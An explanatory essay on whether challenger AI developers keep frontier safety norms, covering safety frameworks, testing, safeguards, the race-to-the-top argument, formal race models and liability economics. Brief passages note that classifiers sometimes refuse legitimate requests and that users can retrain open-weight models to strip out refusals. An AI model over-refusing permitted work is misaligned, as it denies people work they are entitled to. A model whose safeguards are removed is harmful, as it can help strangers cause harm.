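# Do challengers and new entrants keep to frontier AI safety norms?

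## The safety norms, the race-to-the-top argument and the firms in question

Frontier AI safety norms are the practices that governments, researchers and many AI companies expect of anyone who builds the most capable AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it or protecting it from theft. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The leaders are the developers at or very near that level, and in 2025 and 2026 they have mainly been Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The challengers are a larger group that trail the leaders in capability, market share or time of entry and are trying to catch up. They include Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

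Most of the norms began as voluntary promises, and keeping them takes money and time, and sometimes means giving up part of the product. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given the best-known explanation of why a firm that is behind would keep them when nobody forces it to. They argue that competition can itself spread good practice, since no company wants to look more careless than its rivals. This is easier to believe of the leaders than of the challengers, who are short of the time and money that the norms require.

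California and New York now require some of the norms by law. According to Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, those states already require test summaries, safety frameworks and system cards, but not regular risk reports or independent evaluators. Small challengers may not have to meet even these requirements. SB 53, the Californian law, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, according to a statement by Amodei that Anthropic published. Whether challengers keep to the norms voluntarily therefore matters most for small firms, firms outside those states' reach, and practices that the statutes leave out.

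### What the norms ask and what they cost

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one and twenty had pledged to write one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. The commitments are conditional. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer is committed to stronger safeguards before release. Such a policy is easy to write, but keeping to it may require a company to hold back the model with which it hoped to catch up, because nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

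A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. Writing one takes staff time, and publishing it gives journalists, regulators and rivals the developer's own list of the model's faults. Competitors that don't publish a system card don't have to provide such a list.

The main burden of testing for dangerous capabilities is the time it takes. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its scaling policy, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they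 finish. A developer that releases models every few months can hardly wait for such a study. Warnings can also come shortly before a release. In February 2025, Bloomberg Businessweek recounts, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time.

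Outside testing requires a developer to work around other people's timetables, give them access to an unfinished product and give up control over what they conclude. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that Anthropic has its models tested before release by specialist third parties and by the American and British government institutes now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers check whether the models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

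Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer trains some of them into the model; others, such as classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers, run around it on the host's servers. Their typical drawback is that they sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei gave the example of a user who claims to be taking a virology class and asks how to make a particular plasmid. The model has to tell real students from impostors, and refusing a real student annoys a paying customer. He expected that Anthropic could block this narrow range of tasks without hurting the model commercially. The company switched on its stricter tier of protection in May 2025, and in its 2026 announcement it judged that it had done so alone and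 at "reasonable costs". It gave no figure, and costs that are reasonable for a rich company may not be for a start-up.

Weight security means protecting a model's trained parameters from theft, since anyone who has them has the model. The cost rises steeply as the standard gets stricter. Anthropic cites a RAND report on the level of security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. No single company, leading or trailing, can buy that level of security.

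The largest recorded cost of keeping to safety norms came from a delay. Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. Amodei later put the delay at about six months, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Billy Perrigo estimates in *Inside Anthropic* (2024), a profile for TIME, that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is a guess, since a company of roughly 50 people might not have turned an earlier launch into a success like ChatGPT's. Still, it shows why a challenger would expect delay to hurt. Losing a few months matters far more to a product whose selling point is that it has nearly caught up than to one that is already ahead. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on challengers, because a laboratory trial is no cheaper for a company with a tenth of the revenue.

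### The race-to-the-top argument

Anthropic's 2026 announcement defines a race to the top as one in which industry players have incentives to improve their models' safeguards and not to weaken them. In a race to the bottom, as Fortune (2025) summarises Amodei's contrast, companies release products as fast as they can without minding the risks. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had already warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. The same essay argued that serious safety research needs large models and therefore a safety-minded company at the frontier. This gave Anthropic a reason to join the race, but it also needed to explain how joining could make the race better.

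On the podcast, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic put an early team on it and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then took up the subject, some because the research inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic. Amodei also asked new staff who had come for the interpretability work to tell the companies they had turned down, and interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. He conceded that Anthropic loses its advantage each time others copy it, so it has to find another good practice to be first at. The hope is that repeating this will "bid up" the importance of doing the right thing.

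Imitation and recruitment are two of the channels, and customers are a third. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is to show "that a safer technology makes more money". *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) offers slight support, reporting that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But that dispute concerned military use, and a few days of downloads are weak evidence that buyers reward biosecurity testing. The last channel is regulation. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, so that companies lagging on safety would have to follow them.

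Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months of Anthropic's scaling policy "the other companies all followed suit". The company's later announcement makes a narrower claim, naming only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both of which are leaders. Even in their case the cause is uncertain. Philipp Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that rivals under the same regulatory pressure might have written similar frameworks without an example to follow. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that the company released, one founder recalls that they first left the design of the policy to Paul Christiano, an outside researcher, because other firms were less likely to adopt something that came from a single developer. Anthropic's example could also lower standards. When the company loosened its policy in 2026, the research centre GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP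 v3.0* that others would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The central objection is that competition creates real pressure to be safer but doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare author page, argued this in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). He calls the gap the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, while competition can be expected only to lead some to adopt better ones than before. He notes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Raising the average level of safety isn't enough, because people who want to misuse a model can choose the least safe one. If nine developers' models refuse to help with a pathogen and a tenth of similar ability does not, a determined person can use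 the tenth.

Adler adds that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top is enough by itself, and he wants regulation to raise minimum standards. Amodei has moved a long way towards that position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), an essay that accompanied the legislative proposal, he argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, which suggests he does not trust example and reputation alone to bring in every developer.

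### Fast followers, open-weight releasers and late entrants

Challengers differ in how they make money, and so in what the race-to-the-top channels could take away from them.

A fast follower reproduces the leaders' capabilities some months later at lower cost. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million would take about $25 million a year later and a little over $6 million the year after. He also estimated that spending at the frontier was rising about tenfold a year, so a firm that waits only catches up to where the leaders were. The follower sells a similar product for less, so each safety expense reduces its discount, and each month of testing makes the product more dated. But its paying customers, often businesses, can easily switch to near-identical rivals, so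 they could put pressure on the firm if they cared about safety and could see how firms differed on it.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights. They earn nothing from the download itself, but may benefit by hosting the model for customers who don't want to run it, by supporting another business (advertising, in Meta's case), or by gaining standing among programmers and governments. Some safety norms can't be applied to openly released models at any price. Securing weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and a classifier on the company's servers has no effect on copies run elsewhere. Users can retrain the model to undo its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. A developer that concluded its model was too dangerous to release without such protections would have to keep the weights private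 and give up the product it had planned to offer.

A late entrant starts when others already have users, revenue and a reputation. It typically spends investors' money or a parent company's, and its backers want proof that it can catch up. xAI, founded in 2023 after ChatGPT had become well known, is an example. Such a firm has little goodwill to lose and may never have employed the people who would object to a rushed launch. But a late entrant is not necessarily less cautious, because caution can set apart a newcomer that has no other distinction. In 2024 Perrigo described Anthropic as the youngest, smallest and least well-financed of the frontier companies, and the one most expressly committed to safety.

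One firm can be all three, as DeepSeek is. It publishes its weights, and Amodei regards its models as consistent with the existing trend of falling costs. It was also new to the top group. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that three to five American companies had been able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. If DeepSeek skips a safety practice, the reason might be its thin margins, its open release or its late start, and each would need a different remedy.

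### What counts as defection

The word comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Amodei used it to describe his choice in 2022, and told Perrigo that he wanted an industry in which the dilemma no longer arose. It still arises, including for leaders. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), concluded that companies must coordinate to slow the race down.

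A developer can defect from a safety norm in three ways. It can fail to adopt the norm at all, as when a company has no safety framework and publishes no test results. It can adopt the norm only on paper, by having a framework but not running the tests, or by wording the framework so that it remains free to do as it likes. For example, xAI's framework, in the passage METR quotes, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Finally, a developer can abandon a norm it used to follow. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in March 2026 that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and he thought Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

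In the game, firms choose to defect, but a real firm's low standard may not be a choice to defect. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it held back the first Claude, and a firm of that size may have nobody who can design a biosecurity test. A firm's managers may also see the danger differently. METR observes that the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Anthropic admits that its own biological evidence is ambiguous, so a competitor could read similar results and honestly decide that its model is safe enough. Legal requirements also differ, and a practice that Californian law demands of a large developer may be optional for a company elsewhere.

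Each explanation implies different behavior. A company that lacks staff should improve once it is given working tests and classifiers. A company that doubts the danger will leave free tools unused until it sees convincing evidence of the danger. One that only follows local law will meet a standard where the law applies and ignore it elsewhere. A calculating defector should cut back on safety most when it is furthest behind, and should start complying when customers, regulators or rivals make cutting back bad for its business.

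## What formal race models predict for developers that are behind

Game theorists have modeled when a rational developer would cut back on safety, which isn't always when it is furthest behind. In their models, developers compete to be first to a powerful and dangerous technology, and each can go faster by taking less care. The theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Depending on the assumptions, the developer that is behind gives up, gambles, or makes the leader careless without ever winning. Some models describe states and others describe companies, but the trade-off between speed and care is much the same.

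### How a losing follower makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, fixed in advance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk directly, because the losers never finish an AI.

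A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage in capability. The follower can win only if it cuts its safety to more than D below the leader's. So if the leader's safety is s, winning is worth at most a little under s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

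s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, D/e), where 1 is full safety. This matches the formula in the paper. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs and give the same formula.

Suppose e = 0.5 and D = 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower chooses 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, and the leader wins the tie by assumption. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 from losing (half of 0.4) and could get no more than 0.2 by cutting its safety further and winning, so it stays at 0.2. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.3, for a payoff of nearly 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get from losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.4.

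If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level halves to 0.2 and the follower's halves to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. The follower loses in both cases, but its presence determines how much care the leader can take. At the same level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader be completely safe.

In this model, the follower is always less safe than a leader that it puts under pressure. But it takes more care the further behind it is, up to the point where the leader is fully safe, so the dangerous challenger is the one that has nearly caught up. A distant follower would have to give up so much safety to win that winning would hardly be worth it. It might threaten to cut safety that far anyway, but the threat wouldn't be credible, since carrying it out would leave the follower worse off than losing.

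Enmity matters as much as distance. Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner must donate half of the prize, and competitors consider a donation to good causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, because the follower has less to gain by overtaking.

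When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it tends to shrink the gap between the best two. If e = 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Extra teams raise the risk only by being close to winning, so a team that was certain to have no chance wouldn't change the leader's behavior.

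### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

In that model each team makes one choice and its capability never changes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead let competitors learn over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper they call preliminary. Two states race to deploy a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. At any time, a state can wait or deploy a version that its knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can build makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3, however, has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

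A laggard at level 1, facing a leader at level 2, has only one version to deploy, which it barely understands. In one of the paper's examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. A state at level 2 could achieve the same performance with a 1 percent chance by using a version one step below its limit. The laggard would therefore like to wait and learn, but the leader may win in the meantime.

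What the laggard does depends on enmity and on how effective its current technology is. Stafford and colleagues measure effectiveness by the chance that deploying the laggard's technology ends the race, either in victory or in disaster. They multiply this chance by enmity and compare the product with two cutoffs. Under suitable conditions on the other numbers, the possible outcomes are as follows:

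- If the product is no more than twice the risk of cautious deployment (2 percent in the example), both sides can wait until one has mastered the technology, and no disaster happens.
- If the product is above that level but below a higher cutoff, the laggard stays out. The leader waits or deploys cautiously. The danger would increase if the laggard caught up, because both would then deploy.
- If the product is above the higher cutoff, the laggard gambles on technology that it doesn't understand well. The danger would fall if it caught up, because it could then compete with a safer version.

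In the model, the effect of being behind on safety depends on how far behind a developer is and how unwilling it is to lose. A developer that is too far behind to win even by cutting corners gives up. One that is closer and very unwilling to lose is the most reckless competitor. It can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy early to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

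Stafford and colleagues always look at the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, so their figures apply when rivals settle on the safest outcome available, which real rivals might not do. The results also depend on the assumption that a laggard can win without first catching up. If the race instead ended once one side was far enough ahead, they expect that corner-cutting would be worst when the laggard was close to dropping out.

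This implies that the AI companies to worry about are those whose models are good enough to win something important if released before they are ready. A start-up with a weak model gains little from skipping safety tests, at least in the race for first place. High enmity is harder to find in business, because a company's owners and staff would much prefer losing a market, or even going bankrupt, to a catastrophe that kills them. It is easier to imagine between hostile governments, or between companies that believe they are racing on behalf of such governments. The gambling result has some behavioral support, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

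Stafford and colleagues point out that outsiders could lower the risk either by helping a reckless laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard quits. But helping an incapable laggard might only make it capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce enmity or to discourage both sides from deploying. They also find that partial safety improvements can backfire by tempting competitors to use more powerful versions of the technology.

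### What happens when rivals learn where they stand

A follower must know, or think it knows, how far behind it is before it can decide whether to give up or gamble. Armstrong and colleagues found that this information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. The chance is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't respond to a close race by cutting safety. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary.

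These results assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model a higher score only improves a competitor's chance of winning, and a number that they call decisiveness, m, sets how much it does so. If one competitor's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins with probability

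1 / (1 + exp(−0.2m)).

That is 55 percent when m = 1, 73 percent when m = 5, and almost 100 percent when m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone knows how research effort turns into results, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works.

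Learning a rival's position has two opposite effects. Competitors that discover a large gap compete less, and the one behind may stop trying to win. Competitors that discover they are close drastically reduce their safety. Public knowledge of positions is safer than private knowledge when luck plays a large part, because the first effect is then stronger, but it is more dangerous when small advantages decide the race. If building a near-copy of a known model is a predictable engineering job, fast followers may be in the second, more dangerous kind of race.

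In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that public knowledge also stops competitors from starting a dangerous race because they wrongly believe they are behind. Their journal article gives the example of the first atomic bomb. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

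The article also considers a case in which both the winner and the loser of the race affect the risk. This is closer to the present AI industry than a race with a single finished product, because a company that doesn't finish first may still release a powerful model. The more the loser's choices matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a public-good effect: each competitor's care protects everyone but slows only that competitor.

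### A leader that waits while its follower races

None of the models so far captures well how a company can slow down one year and speed up the next. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any moment. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could do this without government intervention.

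In their model, each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and preparation, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the likelihood stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

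Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races at full speed. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. It may stop immediately, or never stop if safety is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile. Firms that are level at the threshold move forward together at speed g.

This equilibrium exists when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing, starting at the threshold, the same value it has under the real risk. The expression (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra profit growth the firms give up by waiting, since two firms that race together advance at speed 1 instead of g.

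In one of the paper's examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two. (At a constant rate of 0.9, the chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster would be about 41 percent.) With these numbers the pacing behavior is an equilibrium, but so is a race in which both firms go at full speed forever. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't maintain lasting joint restraint from a tie at the threshold in an equilibrium of this kind, and if it is above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

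Which of the two equilibria the firms end up in depends on what the leader expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.20, which is the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety and the follower races, they draw level at 0.30. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower then slows down too, and no disaster ever happens. But if the leader expects the follower to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of only about 1.5 percent. The leader can therefore hold back while the follower is racing to catch up, but it needs some assurance that the follower will stop racing once it has.

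That assurance is harder to get if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible only after a delay, as when a company uses it internally before release. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is between the cutoffs, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by shortening the delay.

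Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable firm creates risk, so their result doesn't show that challengers can safely race until they reach the frontier. In their model, a trailing firm adds no danger even if it releases its weights or has no safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen. A firm also can't be more careless than a rival at the same level of capability, because both face the same safety threshold and neither can change it. The result is about when a leader will wait for a follower, and it leaves open whether the follower's own products are dangerous.

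### What another competitor adds

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, even if new entrants are as responsible as the existing firms. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

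There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago Harris (2026), published by the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a late entrant could believe the race is a bad idea and still join it.

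In the model, giving every firm more resources also always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra money can make the race safer because the firms spend some of it on safety, while above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Poorer firms therefore don't always cut more corners, and funding a cash-strapped challenger could help or hurt depending on how many others are in the race.

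Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the number of labs by a different route. Each lab in Gan's model has its own computing power, so a new entrant takes no resources from the others. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main calculation, each lab puts 11 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75 percent comes from another group's worked example, and Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three labs would pick 50 percent.

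That calculation assumes that a new lab adds no danger if all labs keep to the same pace. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Labs may then put less into capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the calculated cases, which cover one to five labs. A challenger can therefore raise the risk by putting pressure on its rivals or by building another dangerous system. Evidence that the leaders haven't lowered their standards would rule out only the first of these.

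### Where the models disagree

Much of the disagreement about followers arises because the models differ on who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so a follower matters because it frightens the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm can cause one, so the leader can sometimes let a follower race. Stafford and colleagues allow a laggard to cause a disaster itself, which is why it can be the most dangerous competitor. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk of skipping safety procedures falls only on the developer that skips them. That may be a reasonable assumption for a product whose failure embarrasses its maker, but it is a poor one for an open-weight model that helps a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

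Whether information about rivals looks dangerous or helpful depends on whether a model lets firms react to each other over time. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each competitor chooses only once, so a competitor that discovers the race is close cuts its safety and its rivals can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival for speeding up by speeding up themselves, but only if they can see what it is doing. A public ranking of capabilities could therefore encourage firms to rush if they think the race is nearly over, but help them restrain each other if they expect to compete for years.

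The theorists also disagree about whether one firm's restraint leads others to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to do the same. In Gan's model, this depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. If one of N equal labs shows a little more restraint, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would have without winning it. That multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With a smaller prize, the others respond by speeding up. If the model is right, a race to the top gets harder to start as challengers join, but the formula assumes equal labs, so it can't show how a weak firm would respond to a strong one.

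None of these models can show whether competition for a good reputation makes challengers keep to safety norms. In the models by Armstrong, Stafford, Fudenberg and Gan and their co-authors, customers don't pay more for safer AI, employees don't leave careless companies, and safety helps a competitor only by making a disaster less likely. These models leave out the pressures that Anthropic hopes will produce a race to the top, so it is unsurprising that racing often wins out over caution in them.

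Most of the models, including Armstrong's, also assume a prize for coming first, but a fast follower can profit in second place by selling a cheaper product. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to ordinary business because a trailing firm earns more as its capability grows, but they chose its profit formula for convenience. Nobody has measured the enmity between, say, DeepSeek and OpenAI, or the rate at which an AI model just above the safety threshold would cause a catastrophe. Without such numbers, we can't use the theory to predict whether a particular challenger will give up, gamble or stop when it catches up.

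## When reputation and liability discipline a small or new firm

However close its rivals are, a company's decision to run a safety test depends heavily on what it would lose if something went wrong. Its customers might leave, and a court might order it to pay for the harm. These threats have less force against a company with few customers or little money to lose.

### Future profit as a reason to behave

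Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court can enforce. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality before buying it, but afterwards they tell everyone how good it was. A firm that sells a low-quality product as a high-quality one makes extra money for one period, and then nobody pays it the higher price again.

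The threat of losing future sales doesn't stop a firm from cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, because the firm earns nothing on those sales. It stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost to give it a steady profit worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

Suppose an honest firm earns H a year forever, while a cheat earns C in a single year and nothing afterwards. At an interest rate r, honesty is worth H/r today and cheating is worth C/(1 + r), so honesty pays as long as

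C/H < (1 + r)/r.

If the firm discounts future profits at 5 percent a year, it stays honest unless cheating once would earn it more than 21 years' profit. At 25 percent, which may be closer to the return investors expect from a risky start-up, that threshold falls to five years' profit.

A fast follower that sells near-frontier AI at a thin markup has little profit to lose if customers stop trusting it. But a young company may have more at stake than its current profits. Klein and Leffler note that a smaller markup is enough to keep a firm honest when demand for its product is growing, because more of its profit lies in the future. Money spent on advertising, or on equipment the firm couldn't resell, also acts as collateral, because the firm loses it if its customers leave.

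The reasoning fails near the end of a firm's life. If everyone knows which year will be its last, the firm will cheat in that year, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality, which removes the firm's reason to be honest the year before. The same logic then applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Customers rarely know the date, so honesty can survive. Still, a start-up that expects to run out of money in six months has much the same incentives as a firm in its last year.

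All of this assumes that customers eventually notice bad quality and mind it. They would notice if an appliance sold as quiet was noisy. But in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare AI systems with aviation software, whose safety consumers can't check, and point out that AI failures are likely to harm people who never bought the product. For example, a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen may work well for every customer.

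### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers even when its customers overlook that harm, but they can't collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because nobody can collect the rest.

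In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident to p(x). If an accident would do harm h, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If its assets y are smaller than h and it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as they rise.

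As an invented example, suppose that skipping a set of tests saves a developer $50 million and adds a 1 percent chance of a serious incident. An established company would lose $50 billion in such an incident, counting damages and lost business, while a new entrant would lose its whole value of $1 billion. The expected loss is $500 million for the established company and $10 million for the entrant, so only the entrant skips the tests, even if it is no greedier and holds the same view of the danger. With these figures, skipping the tests saves money on average for any developer that would lose less than $5 billion in an incident.

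The answer changes if someone else's money is at stake or if the entrant has more to lose than its present value. The variations below are also invented.

| Who decides | What it could lose | Expected loss from skipping | Runs the $50 million tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $50 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Entrant on its own | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| Entrant whose parent company would lose another $9 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
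| Entrant whose business customers, worth $5 billion in future profit, would all leave | $6 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| Owners about to sell the entrant's shares for $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| The same owners, if only a fifth of the risk falls before the sale | $20 billion | $40 million | No |

A rich parent company makes a subsidiary more careful only if the parent itself stands to lose from the harm the subsidiary causes. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties connected with the company that causes the harm, such as a parent that owns its shares. This reduces risk to the extent that the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Without that extension, a rich company could put its riskiest product in a thinly funded subsidiary and be no more careful than a start-up, unless it feared for its own reputation.

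Business customers can change the result because they may buy large amounts for years, but the margin in the example is small. If only half of them would leave, the entrant's possible loss falls to $3.5 billion, and the entrant skips the tests again.

A planned share sale can strengthen or weaken the owners' reason to test. Before the sale, an incident could ruin their best chance of a large payout. Once they have sold all their shares, the buyers bear the loss from any later incident, so the sale resembles the known last period in Klein and Leffler's model. Owners have a stronger reason to test if they keep most of their shares or if investors ask for the test results before buying.

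The incentive to test also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a company that took proper care owes nothing for an accident. Suppose testing cuts the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, testing saves the company 1 percent of what it could lose, so testing is worthwhile only if the company has at least $5 billion at stake. Under negligence, testing removes the whole 2 percent risk of having to pay, so $2.5 billion is enough. Shavell shows more generally that some firms with limited assets take proper care under negligence but would not under strict liability. To apply negligence, however, a court must decide what proper care is. This is still unsettled for AI developers, although widely accepted safety norms might help a court decide.

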